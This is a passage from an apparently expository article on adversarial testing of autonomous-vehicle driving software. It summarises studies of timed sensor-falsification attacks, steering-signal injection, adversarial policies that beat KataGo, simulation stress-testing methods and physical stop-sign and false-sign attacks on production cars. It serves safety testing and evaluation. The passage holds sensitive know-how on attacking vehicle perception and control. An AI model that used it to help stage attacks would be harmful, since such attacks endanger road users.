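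An adversary has trouble learning under such a tight limit because it seldom causes a collision by luck. Fan and colleagues therefore collected successful attacks by earlier adversaries and trained an "expert" to imitate them. They rewarded the new adversary for acting like the expert, and reduced this reward as the adversary improved.

| Target and task | Collisions without attack | Collisions, adversary trained without expert | Collisions, expert-guided adversary | Average changes, expert-guided |
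|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 63.7% | 3.1 |
| PPO, merge | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 2.7 |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 81.2% | 2.7 |
| SAC, merge | 1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 3.0 |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 80.5% | 2.9 |
| TD3, merge | 0% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 3.1 |

About three false observations were enough to cause a collision in more than half of the drives in every row. The expert's guidance made less difference, raising the average collision rate from 64% to 72%. Most of that increase came from TD3's left turn, and in TD3's merge the guided adversary did worse. Imitation alone was weaker still, and against the PPO policy the expert caused collisions in 51% of left turns and only 16% of merges.

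These results don't compare a few changes with constant ones. The main evidence on that is an earlier paper by Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), *Less is More*, which reports collision rates above 90% with about three changes in most cases, and an "attack efficiency" at least 130% higher than that of an unlimited attack. But the efficiency score falls with each added change. The 2025 paper calculates it as the collision rate times e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of changes, so an attack with three changes would score nearly four times as high as one with 30 even if both caused collisions in 90% of drives. The efficiency figure therefore shows that well-timed changes do more damage per change, but not that they cause more collisions in total. Damage per change matters to an attacker who has few chances or wants to stay hidden.

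The 2025 attack also needs white-box knowledge of the policy, because it uses the policy's gradients to calculate its changes, and deep enough access to alter numbers inside the driving software. A roadside attacker would have to create the same errors through the sensors.

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, tested something closer to a roadside attack. In a simple racing game viewed from above, they put a patterned rectangle on the ground to steer a learned driver to a position they had chosen. They trained a model to predict how each action would change the next view, then optimised one fixed pattern over 25 steps. The attack deliberately used compounding errors, because the pattern only had to lead the car to the target over many steps. The car reached the chosen positions, though not always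 at the right angle, while random patterns had much less effect. The attack was white-box, the pattern could be very conspicuous, and its effect weakened when the rectangle was partly out of view.

Timing also affects how a tester should inject faults. If the dangerous part of a one-minute drive is a junction that takes two seconds to cross, a single false reading at a random moment will miss it 29 times out of 30. A policy could pass many such tests and still fail whenever an attacker waits for the junction.

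### When the attacker disturbs the steering

An attacker can also interfere with the policy's output. In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared how three kinds of driving software respond when someone disturbs the steering. The attack is black-box, but it requires enough access inside the vehicle to add to its steering signal. It is realistic to assume that a dishonest mechanic has this access, but not that a passer-by does.

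In the CARLA simulator, a car travelling at 16 metres per second had to overtake six slower cars. The attacker disturbed its steering only while it was alongside or nearly alongside another car. Each new steering command combined 10% of the latest adjustment with 90% of the previous command, which smoothed the steering. Even at full strength, the attacker could therefore shift the command by only 0.1 in one step, on a scale where 1 is full lock. But if the software did not counteract them, these shifts would add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, after ten steps, or one second.

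The software does resist, but how well it does so depends on its design:

| Design | How it steers | Small disturbances | Large disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | A feedback controller corrects departures from a planned path | Stays accurate | Highly vulnerable |
| End-to-end | A network turns camera images into steering | Less precise, even without an attack | Copes better than the modular design |
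| Feature-fused | A network uses eight numbers, such as the deviation from the planned path | Stays stable | Gets much worse above a threshold |

An earlier study by the same group, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, found the modular design more resistant to attack. Attacks mostly succeeded once the average disturbance passed about 0.6 for the modular car and 0.5 for the end-to-end one. The two findings may be compatible, since the later paper mainly measures how far the car strays from its path. A car could need a stronger disturbance to crash but stray further once it receives one, so testers should report both measures.

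"Copes better" is also only a relative claim. At full strength, the attack cut the end-to-end car's driving score by 84%. In the earlier study, successful attacks caused a collision in an average of 1.14 seconds for the modular car and 0.87 seconds for the end-to-end car. Both times are shorter than the 1.25 seconds the study gives as the best human reaction time in complex real conditions, so a supervising driver would probably react too late.

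Timing mattered here too, as the trained attacker did much better than simpler ones that had not learned when and which way to push. At full strength, an attacker with only a motion sensor was nearly as effective as one with a camera.

Wu and colleagues then combined the modular car's feedback controller with a learned correction that switches on when a detector finds signs of an attack. This reduced the deviation from the path by up to 78%. But they tuned all three designs for one motorway scenario, so the ranking might change on a town street.

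### Opponents that only behave strangely

An adversary can also attack by driving or walking in a way the policy has never practised against, without tampering with the sensors, software or steering. Researchers call the learned behaviour of such an opponent an adversarial policy. In an early example, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained a second agent in simulation whose actions changed the environment and so attacked the first agent indirectly, according to *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022).

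The best-known case is an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is, and the adversary captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

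Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added hand-written examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the program took turns to train against each other, and separately tried replacing the program's neural network with a different type. The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended programs:

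| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 92%, with a variant of the old attack | 8% |
| Hand-written examples | 91%, with a different trick | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90%, with a variant of the old attack | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81%, with another variant | 5% |

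The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks. More search helped but didn't solve the problem. The adversary that won 90% of its games still won 42% when the defended program searched far more deeply.

People saw little difference between the variants and found them about equally easy to counter, but the program's defence against one didn't work against the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this, because a program that plays only against copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions. A driving policy trained among copies of itself, or among recordings of ordinary traffic, could have a similar gap.

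### How far the comparison with traffic holds

Tseng and colleagues studied only Go, so applying their results to traffic is an inference. In some ways, Go should be easier to defend than driving. A Go opponent has a limited number of legal moves, while a driver can vary speed and position continuously. Go is also purely competitive, so guarding against the opponent doesn't conflict with playing well. Guarding against other drivers can conflict with driving well, because a car that treated them all as attackers would be too cautious to merge.

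But physics lets the car guard against sudden braking with a simple rule about following distance, a defence that has no equivalent in Go. Suppose the car follows another vehicle at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and can brake as hard as the vehicle ahead. It then needs a gap of 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres to avoid a collision, however suddenly the other driver brakes. The rule doesn't protect it from a driver who cuts in three metres ahead and brakes hard, but a human driver with the same reaction time couldn't avoid that collision either.

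Attacks are also harder to practise on the road. The Go adversaries trained over many games and could query the program they were attacking. A prankster gets only a few attempts against a real robotaxi, and anyone who tries to cause a crash may be hurt or arrested. An attacker with more resources could practise in a simulator against a similar policy and hope the attack transfers. Once someone has found a trick that works, others may be able to copy it from a video, much as a person learned the Go attack from a computer.

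These limits apply much less to an adversary who only wants the car to stop. Someone can repeatedly stand at the kerb as if about to cross and then step back, at little risk and perhaps without breaking any law. The Go results therefore give robotaxi operators more reason to worry about needless stops than about crashes. An army attacking a supply vehicle may ignore the road rules and accept losing a vehicle of its own, so physics would be its main limit.

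Two of the standards that Tseng and colleagues use for Go would also suit a road test. The first is that the program shouldn't make a losing mistake that a human would avoid. Testers can put human drivers through the same scenes in a simulator, so that they don't blame the policy for a collision nobody could have prevented. The second is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins reliably. Measuring this means training a new adversary after every fix, using hostile traffic generated in simulation. After its first defence, KataGo lost no games to the old adversary, so it would have passed a test that used only that adversary.

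## Searching for failures in simulation

Training a new adversary after every fix is practical only in simulation, where the adversary can cause thousands of crashes without hurting anyone. The tester specifies what may change and what counts as a failure, and a program searches for combinations of changes that make the vehicle fail, so the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which behaviour will defeat it.

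### Setting up the search

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates its method on about the simplest useful case, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each time step, the search chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. Over 100 steps, that makes 600 numbers for one pedestrian.

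The variables a search changes limit which failures it can find. This search could combine an odd movement with a sensor error, but it couldn't find a crash that depends on low sun. A tester can take the variables from the coverage table and the description of the adversary. For example, a prankster on foot controls their own movement but not the car's measurement errors.

The search also needs limits on behaviour, or it may produce unrealistic failures, such as a pedestrian running into the car at 60 mph. A tester can cap speeds and accelerations, or penalise unusual behaviour, as Koren and colleagues did by treating a steady walk as the most likely movement. In a security test, the limits should allow anything the adversary could do, even if ordinary people rarely do it.

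A failure score can guide the search by measuring how close each run came to a failure. A plain yes or no gives no guidance until the search causes its first crash. Koren and colleagues therefore deducted 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, so a near miss scored better than a wide one. To look for needless stops, a tester could instead score how many seconds the car stands still with a clear way ahead.

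One fault can cause hundreds of the crashes a search finds, so testers should group them by what happened just before impact, such as which object the car ignored or when it began to brake. It also helps to look for scenarios where a small change alters the car's behaviour. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a search for such scenarios. Comparing two nearly identical runs, one where the car stops and one where it swerves, can show which detail changed the outcome.

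The tester then replays one case from each group, first exactly and then with small changes. The pedestrian might start 10 cm to the left or a tenth of a second later. If the car still crashes after most of these changes, a person could probably stage the scene. If a shift of 1 cm prevents the crash, few adversaries could reproduce it. An exact replay requires a record of every random input. Koren and colleagues have this record automatically because their search chooses the inputs.

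### Four ways to search

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The best search method depends on the aim and on whether the vehicle faces a deliberate opponent.

| Method | Question it answers | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | How often does the vehicle fail in these conditions? | Failures are fairly common, or the tester needs a failure rate |
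| Falsification | Can anything make the vehicle break this rule? | The rule is precise and any violation matters |
| Adaptive stress testing | What is the most probable way to fail? | The tester has a good model of ordinary behaviour and must decide what to fix first |
| Trained adversary | What could an opponent who reacts to the vehicle achieve? | Someone may attack deliberately, and the tester can afford many runs |

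Random sampling draws each setting from a chosen distribution and runs the simulation with those settings. The runs are independent, so they support simple statistics, but a failure that occurs once in a million runs takes about a million runs to find. Random runs can also start a more directed search. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) sampled scenes at random, kept those in which the vehicle scored worst, and trained a network to generate more like them. For a self-driving agent, the settings varied were the weather and the height and tilt of the camera. This method finds a range of settings that cause failures, which is more useful for diagnosis than a single example.

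Falsification turns a safety rule into a number that becomes negative when the vehicle breaks the rule. For a rule about following distance, the number could be

ρ = min over t of [g(t) − g_safe(t)]

where g(t) is the gap at time t and g_safe(t) is the gap the rule requires. If the rule requires 7.5 metres and the gap never falls below 9, ρ is 1.5. The search changes the scene, keeps the changes that reduce ρ, and continues until ρ falls below zero. It can get stuck when every small change increases ρ, even if a very different scene would break the rule, so testers should start it from several places. The failure it finds may also be extremely improbable.

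Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) argues that developers of systems such as self-driving cars can't eliminate every failure in a complex environment, so they need to know which ones are most likely. Lee also describes a version that finds failures in one system that don't occur in another, which is useful for checking whether a software update has introduced new faults.

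In Koren and colleagues' version, each step before a collision costs

log(1 + M)

where M measures how far the pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors depart from what the model expects, relative to their normal spread. The search tries to reach a collision at the lowest total cost. But this cost is only a rough stand-in for probability. Ten steps with M = 1 cost 6.9 in total, while a single step with M = 10 costs 2.4, so the search prefers one violent movement to ten slight ones. Under the bell-shaped distribution that Koren and colleagues assumed, the ten slight movements are far more probable. A tester should therefore recalculate the probabilities before ranking the failures.

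In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found two further problems with the method. It tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They obtained a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

A trained adversary learns to respond to the vehicle, so it can exploit a weakness when one appears. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes adversarial methods as the most effective current way to generate scenarios with moving traffic.

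### A lead car that learned to cause crashes

An early example shows how much a trained adversary can add to ordinary testing. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a simulated car to make the car behind hit it. The following car controlled only its speed, with the goal of staying two seconds behind. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and earned more reward as the time gap between the cars shrank.

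The researchers tested two existing policies, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Both had already completed ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car with hand-designed manoeuvres, including emergency ones:

| | Imitation policy | Reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in ten-hour test | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest time gap in ten-hour test | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
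| Collisions in 50,000 adversarial runs | 11,227 | 16 |

The imitation policy looked safer in the ordinary test because it kept a larger gap, but it looked less safe in the adversarial test. Whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, the policy accelerated to close it, even if the car ahead was already braking. The adversary learned to exploit this by opening a gap, waiting until the follower was accelerating hard, and then braking.

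The policy's flaw appeared within its training conditions, at least for speed. The adversary caused hundreds of collisions per training run even when it stayed between 17 and 30 metres per second, the range in which both policies had trained. The reinforcement-learning policy, by contrast, crashed only when the adversary could exceed that range.

Each training run tended to settle on one trick, and different runs found different ones. A tester should train several adversaries, since a single adversary may repeat the same crash thousands of times and miss other weaknesses. The comparison involved only two small policies on a straight road, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally safer.

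Kuutti and colleagues criticised the pedestrian-crossing work because the pedestrian was at fault in most of its collisions. Fault matters for liability, but an adversary may not mind being at fault, so a comparison with human drivers is a better guide in a security test.

### Keeping the attacker close to real traffic

A cap on acceleration doesn't ensure realistic driving, since a car can weave absurdly without exceeding it. ADV-0, a more recent method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), starts with a model trained to generate plausible paths for surrounding traffic. It then favours the paths that make the tested car do badly:

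P_adv(Y) ∝ P_traffic(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ)

Y is a possible path for another vehicle, P_traffic is its probability under the traffic model, and J is the total reward the tested car would earn if the other vehicle took that path. A smaller τ puts more weight on harming the car and less on realism.

Suppose the traffic model allows three paths:

| Path | Probability in ordinary traffic | Tested car's reward | Share chosen, τ = 1 | Share chosen, τ = 0.3 |
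|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle merge | 90% | 5 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| Sharp cut-in | 9.99% | 2 | 69% | 56% |
| Swerve across three lanes | 0.01% | 0 | 0.5% | 44% |

With τ = 1, the attacker mostly chooses the sharp cut-in, which is harmful but fairly ordinary. With τ = 0.3, it chooses the swerve almost half the time, which hardly anyone does on the road.

ADV-0 also updates the attacker as the tested car improves. It compares pairs of paths, trains the traffic generator to favour the more harmful path in each pair, and penalises the generator for diverging too far from the original traffic model.

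The attacker reduces the car's total reward, which includes progress and comfort as well as safety, so it can find failures that a search for collisions would miss. In some examples, the car stalled at a junction or strayed from its intended path without hitting anything. This makes the method useful for an operator worried about pranksters who only want to stop its taxis.

ADV-0 raised the collision rate of a reinforcement-learning policy from 16.8% in recorded traffic to 40.7%. A simpler "heuristic" attacker raised it to 69.6%. A higher collision rate may only mean that the attacker drives less plausibly, so it isn't a good way to choose between search methods.

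To save time, ADV-0 estimates the harm from each candidate path using the car's recent drives instead of simulating them all. This shortcut didn't always find the most harmful candidate. In a test, the car's average reward was 29.9 under attacks chosen this way, compared with 27.6 when the researchers simulated every candidate.

The traffic model also restricts the attacker in a way that suits ordinary roads better than a battlefield. If nobody in the recorded traffic deliberately blocked a lane, the model may give that behaviour almost no probability. Someone testing against a military adversary should loosen the restriction or add such behaviour to the model. ADV-0 also can't find misleading patterns or signs, because it doesn't yet work with camera images.

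### Bushes, shadows and inconsistent replays

A search for off-road failures can rearrange the scenery. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Generate Adversarial Scenarios for Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (Sender, Brudnak and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that looks for unsuspicious scenes that lead a vehicle to crash. SAE's page lists the paper under the 2024 US ground vehicle symposium, but the citation there dates the presentation to August 2022. A related paper, *Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation of Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (Sender, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022), uses the approach to look for scenes that lead to needlessly long routes.

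In the second paper, the generator placed up to 32 trees and bushes on flat ground between the vehicle and its destination. The failure score was mainly R², where R is the length of the route driven divided by the length of the best route. Sharp turning added to the score. A vehicle that took the best route scored about 1, and one that took a route twice as long scored at least about 4.

The researchers deliberately gave the vehicle a flaw by training its perception software only on scenes with barberry bushes, although the test scenes also contained juniper trees. The software mistook shadows for obstacles. Of about 5,000 generated scenes with eight obstacles, 682 scored at least 3, a score the researchers considered worth investigating. In many of the difficult scenes, the vehicle drove in a loop or went around nearly all the obstacles.

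When a search finds no failures, a good way to check the search method is to add known faults to a copy of the software and run the same search on it. If the search misses most of the planted faults, then finding no failures in the original software is only weak evidence that there are none. Sender and colleagues ran each experiment only once and didn't compare their generator with random placement, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

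The main problem was that the vehicle often behaved very differently when the researchers reran a scene, and they didn't know why. In one replay that did resemble the original, the vehicle circled partly because it couldn't change speed, so it couldn't slow down to make a tight turn.

A tester shouldn't discard a failure because it doesn't recur in every replay, since real vehicles also vary from run to run. If it recurs in 3 of 20 replays, the tester should report that rate and investigate what differs between them. But an unexplained difference between supposedly identical runs may be a fault in the simulator, and until someone explains it, the tester can't confirm a fix by replaying the scene once.

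### From staged crashes to a real crash rate

A search produces far more crashes than ordinary traffic would, so its crash rate doesn't tell an operator how often to expect one. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes dangerous events more common, then gives each resulting crash less weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ crash(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, crash(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of that run's events in ordinary traffic, and q is their probability in the test.

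Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on 1 drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cases. Its true crash rate from cut-ins is 2 in a million drives. Random sampling would take 500,000 drives on average to find one crash. If the tester makes sharp cut-ins happen on 1 drive in 10, then 10,000 drives will contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 20 × 0.001/10,000, again 2 in a million.

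In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to choose when to make adversarial manoeuvres. They trained it only on dangerous moments, because most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 0.321% of runs with this traffic and in 0.0000158% with ordinary traffic. Once the results were weighted to correct for the adversarial manoeuvres, the two estimates of the crash rate matched.

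Random sampling took 190 million runs to produce the roughly 30 crashes needed for an estimate accurate to about 30%. With the trained traffic, an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer, was enough for the same accuracy.

The method works only if the test traffic can produce every event that could cause a crash in ordinary traffic. If it can't produce one of them, the estimate leaves out the resulting crashes without any warning. The study varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues note that other conditions, such as weather, would need more data.

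The weighted rate is still an average over ordinary traffic, so it helps an operator estimate the risk of accidents but not of attacks. To find out what an adversary could do, the tester should keep the unweighted list of crashes and check which ones someone could stage.

### What 300 runs without a failure mean

Suppose a vehicle completes 300 independent, randomly sampled runs without failing. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a larger number of runs n, this limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

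This limit applies only to the conditions sampled, in the proportions sampled. If all 300 runs took place in daylight, they give no limit for night. The runs must also be independent. Thirty near-copies of each of ten scenes may provide little more information than ten runs would, and ten runs without a failure give a limit of 26%.

The 300 runs, like miles of ordinary driving, don't bound how often the vehicle would fail against someone who searches for the worst case. A vehicle that fails in 0.2% of possible scenes has a 55% chance of passing all 300 runs (0.998³⁰⁰).

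Replacing the random runs with 300 attempts by a search doesn't solve this. Each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so the attempts aren't independent and the 1% limit no longer applies. A longer search might also find a failure that the first 300 attempts missed. In one of Kuutti and colleagues' speed ranges, the adversary's first collision with the reinforcement-learning policy came, on average, after 2,451 of its 2,500 runs. If they had stopped at 2,000, they would have reported no collisions in that range.

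A report of an unsuccessful search should state the search method, what it could vary, how many runs it used, how many times it restarted and how many planted faults it found. These details show how thoroughly the tester searched, but they can't be converted into a probability that no failure exists.

### Checking that a failure is real

Developers often object that a simulated failure may be an artefact of the simulator. This is a serious concern, because a search finds flaws in the simulator as readily as flaws in the vehicle. If the simulated tyres lose grip too easily, for instance, the search may keep finding skids that wouldn't happen on a real road.

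The easiest way to check whether a crash is due to a simulator error is to replay the scene in a second simulator with different physics and graphics. For example, *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied its scenario generator in a second simulator, MetaDrive. If the crash occurs in both simulators, an error in one of them is less likely to be the cause. If it occurs in only one, the tester should find the moment when the two runs diverge, since either simulator could be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators use the same vehicle model or 3D objects.

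Real sensor data can show whether a failure depends on artificial images. The same study checked its retrained model on 140 segments of real driving because simulated and real scenes look different. But replaying recorded data isn't a closed-loop test, so it can't show everything that would happen next.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of real data. The researchers trained three kinds of path-predicting model on drives recorded in Ingolstadt, Germany, then ran them on live data in an Audi Q8 without letting them control the car. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users. The researchers tested each model at three intersections, without an attack and under each of two white-box attacks on these numbers, for a total of 27 configurations.

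Without an attack, every model's predicted final position was within 9 cm of the true one. A one-step attack increased the error to 1.9–3.0 metres, and an attack that refined its changes over ten steps increased it to 5.3–8.0 metres. Under the ten-step attack, a different model had the smallest final error at each intersection, so testing at only one intersection would have given a misleading ranking.

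An attack can be unrealistic even when it uses real data. Mohan and colleagues allowed every number to change by up to 0.05, whatever it measured. That is 5 cm for the position of another car, but for lane curvature, assuming the usual unit of 1/metre, it is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the 8-metre error may therefore come from changes that would be hard to produce by attacking a sensor. The attack also bypassed the sensors, and the test wasn't closed-loop.

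A track test adds the real vehicle's brakes, tyres and delays to the simulation. Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while its software responded to virtual traffic, so collisions caused no damage. They estimated its crash rate with 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each. Because virtual cars have no physical bodies, this test reveals less about whether the sensors would detect real ones.

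There is also indirect evidence that simulated failures can reflect real weaknesses. The ADV-0 paper tested policies on dangerous and unusual scenes from real driving records, with the surrounding traffic reacting to the car. Policies trained only on recorded traffic had near misses in 89.5% of these scenes, compared with 63.5% for policies trained against ADV-0. If the attacks had exploited only artefacts, training against them probably wouldn't have helped this much. However, the cars still drove in a simulator, so the result is better evidence that the traffic was realistic than that the physics was.

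Testers can measure how far to trust the simulator by replaying simulated failures on a track. If eight of ten recur, the failures they haven't replayed deserve more attention than if only two recur. They should also replay some scenes that the vehicle passed in simulation, because replaying only the failures would never reveal real ones that the simulator missed.

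## Measuring the effect on a complete vehicle

An attack has component-level success if it fools one module, such as the sign detector, and vehicle-level success if it changes what the vehicle does. Researchers usually report the component-level rate because it is much easier to measure, but tracking and planning can filter out a detector error before it affects the car's movement. Tests on commercially available cars show that the gap between the two rates can be large.

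### Sign attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. The researchers used three published attacks that hide signs and designed each on two public detectors. This produced six altered versions of each sign, and so 30 combinations of version and function. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

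| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Hid stop sign from car 1 | Hid stop sign from car 2 | Hid speed limit from cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |

The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, because 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. But all the successes were against car 2's stop-sign function, which two of the six altered signs defeated every time. The original success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE never succeeded despite having by far the highest original rate, and RP₂ succeeded despite having the lowest.

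The original code wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. Weak copies probably don't explain the failures, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, in the same kind of test. Stored maps can't explain the failures either, because no map would include newly installed signs on a car park roof.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests. Wang and colleagues already needed more than two hours per car, and they estimated that 30 runs of each sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

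The researchers also judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display at the right time, not by whether the car slowed down. That is a fair test of a system that informs a driver, but the signs a robotaxi displays could differ from the signs it responds to.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. To test this, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present and dropped it only after passing its position, however long that took. An ordinary object tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

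To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A false sign has to work only once. If pᵢ is the chance that a real sign stays hidden at moment i, qᵢ is the chance that the car detects a false one, and the m moments are independent, then

P(real sign hidden throughout) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

P(false sign stored) = 1 − (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − qₘ)

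If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a stop sign in each of 20 frames, it has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach (0.9²⁰). A false sign with a 10% chance of being detected in each frame has an 88% chance of being stored (1 − 0.9²⁰). The hiding attack is therefore far less likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though its success rate per frame is nine times as high.

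The number of chances a car has to register a sign depends on its speed. If the car can read a sign from 45 metres and needs one second to store it, it gets about 20 chances at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. With three chances, the same hiding attack works 73% of the time. The rooftop test may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks would work on a street.

Moments on a real approach aren't independent, either. Glare that hides a sign now will probably still hide it half a second later. If the 20 moments fall into four groups of five, and each group succeeds or fails together, the hiding attack works 66% of the time and the false sign 34%. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the rates return to 90% and 10%. This correlation makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one, so a tester should count successes over whole approaches instead of multiplying per-frame success rates.

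An attack's average success rate over the approach can also mislead. An attack that always works at 19 moments and never at the twentieth averages 95%, but the car detects the sign at the twentieth moment and stores it every time. The chance of hiding a sign throughout the approach can't be higher than the chance of hiding it at the attack's worst moment, whether or not the results at different moments are correlated.

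Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to published attacks that had full white-box knowledge of research detectors. RP₂ succeeded in 57% of frames but in an estimated 7% of approaches, and the version of SIB that hides signs succeeded in 87% of frames but in an estimated 45% of approaches. The version of SIB that creates false signs worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but in an estimated 88% of approaches. These estimates assume that success at one moment is independent of success at another, so they are probably too low for hiding and too high for false signs.

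Newer tests fit this pattern. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that software recognizes as signs. Two production cars from leading brands displayed the false sign in 97% of drives, with ten drives per scenario. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success wouldn't be counted several times. The cars and attack patterns differed from those in the hiding tests, so memory may not explain the whole difference between 97% and 6.67%. But a car that has resisted attempts to hide signs still needs a separate test with false ones.

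Memory can't fully explain the hiding results. None of the six altered stop signs fooled car 1, which had no such memory, but two of them fooled car 2, which had it. The detectors probably differ in what fools them.

### Misses that come too early to matter

A car can miss a stop sign in most frames and still stop for it, even without a long memory of the sign. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed stop signs from up to 45 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates, with its tracker, planner and controller running as usual. The strongest attack had a miss rate of 71%. In tests at 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, no attack made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it obeyed an unaltered sign.

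At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack had a miss rate of 53%, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it. The tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake, so later misses made no difference.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages the miss rates over nine stretches of road, and the detector couldn't see even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Its miss rate without any attack, averaged in the same way, was 66%, so the attack added about five percentage points. A component-level miss rate means little without the rate for an unaltered sign.

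The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work in the stretch where missing the sign matters, between the point where the car can first detect it and the point where the car must brake. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one attack on the YOLOv5 detector, the overall miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 mph went from none to ten out of ten. At 25 mph, where the car could brake later, even an improved version caused just one violation in ten. The early attacks therefore failed mainly because they were not designed for the stretch where the car must detect the sign.

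The result also depended on software settings. When the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in half the runs with gentle braking and in none with harder braking. A software update that makes braking more comfortable could therefore make a previously harmless attack dangerous.

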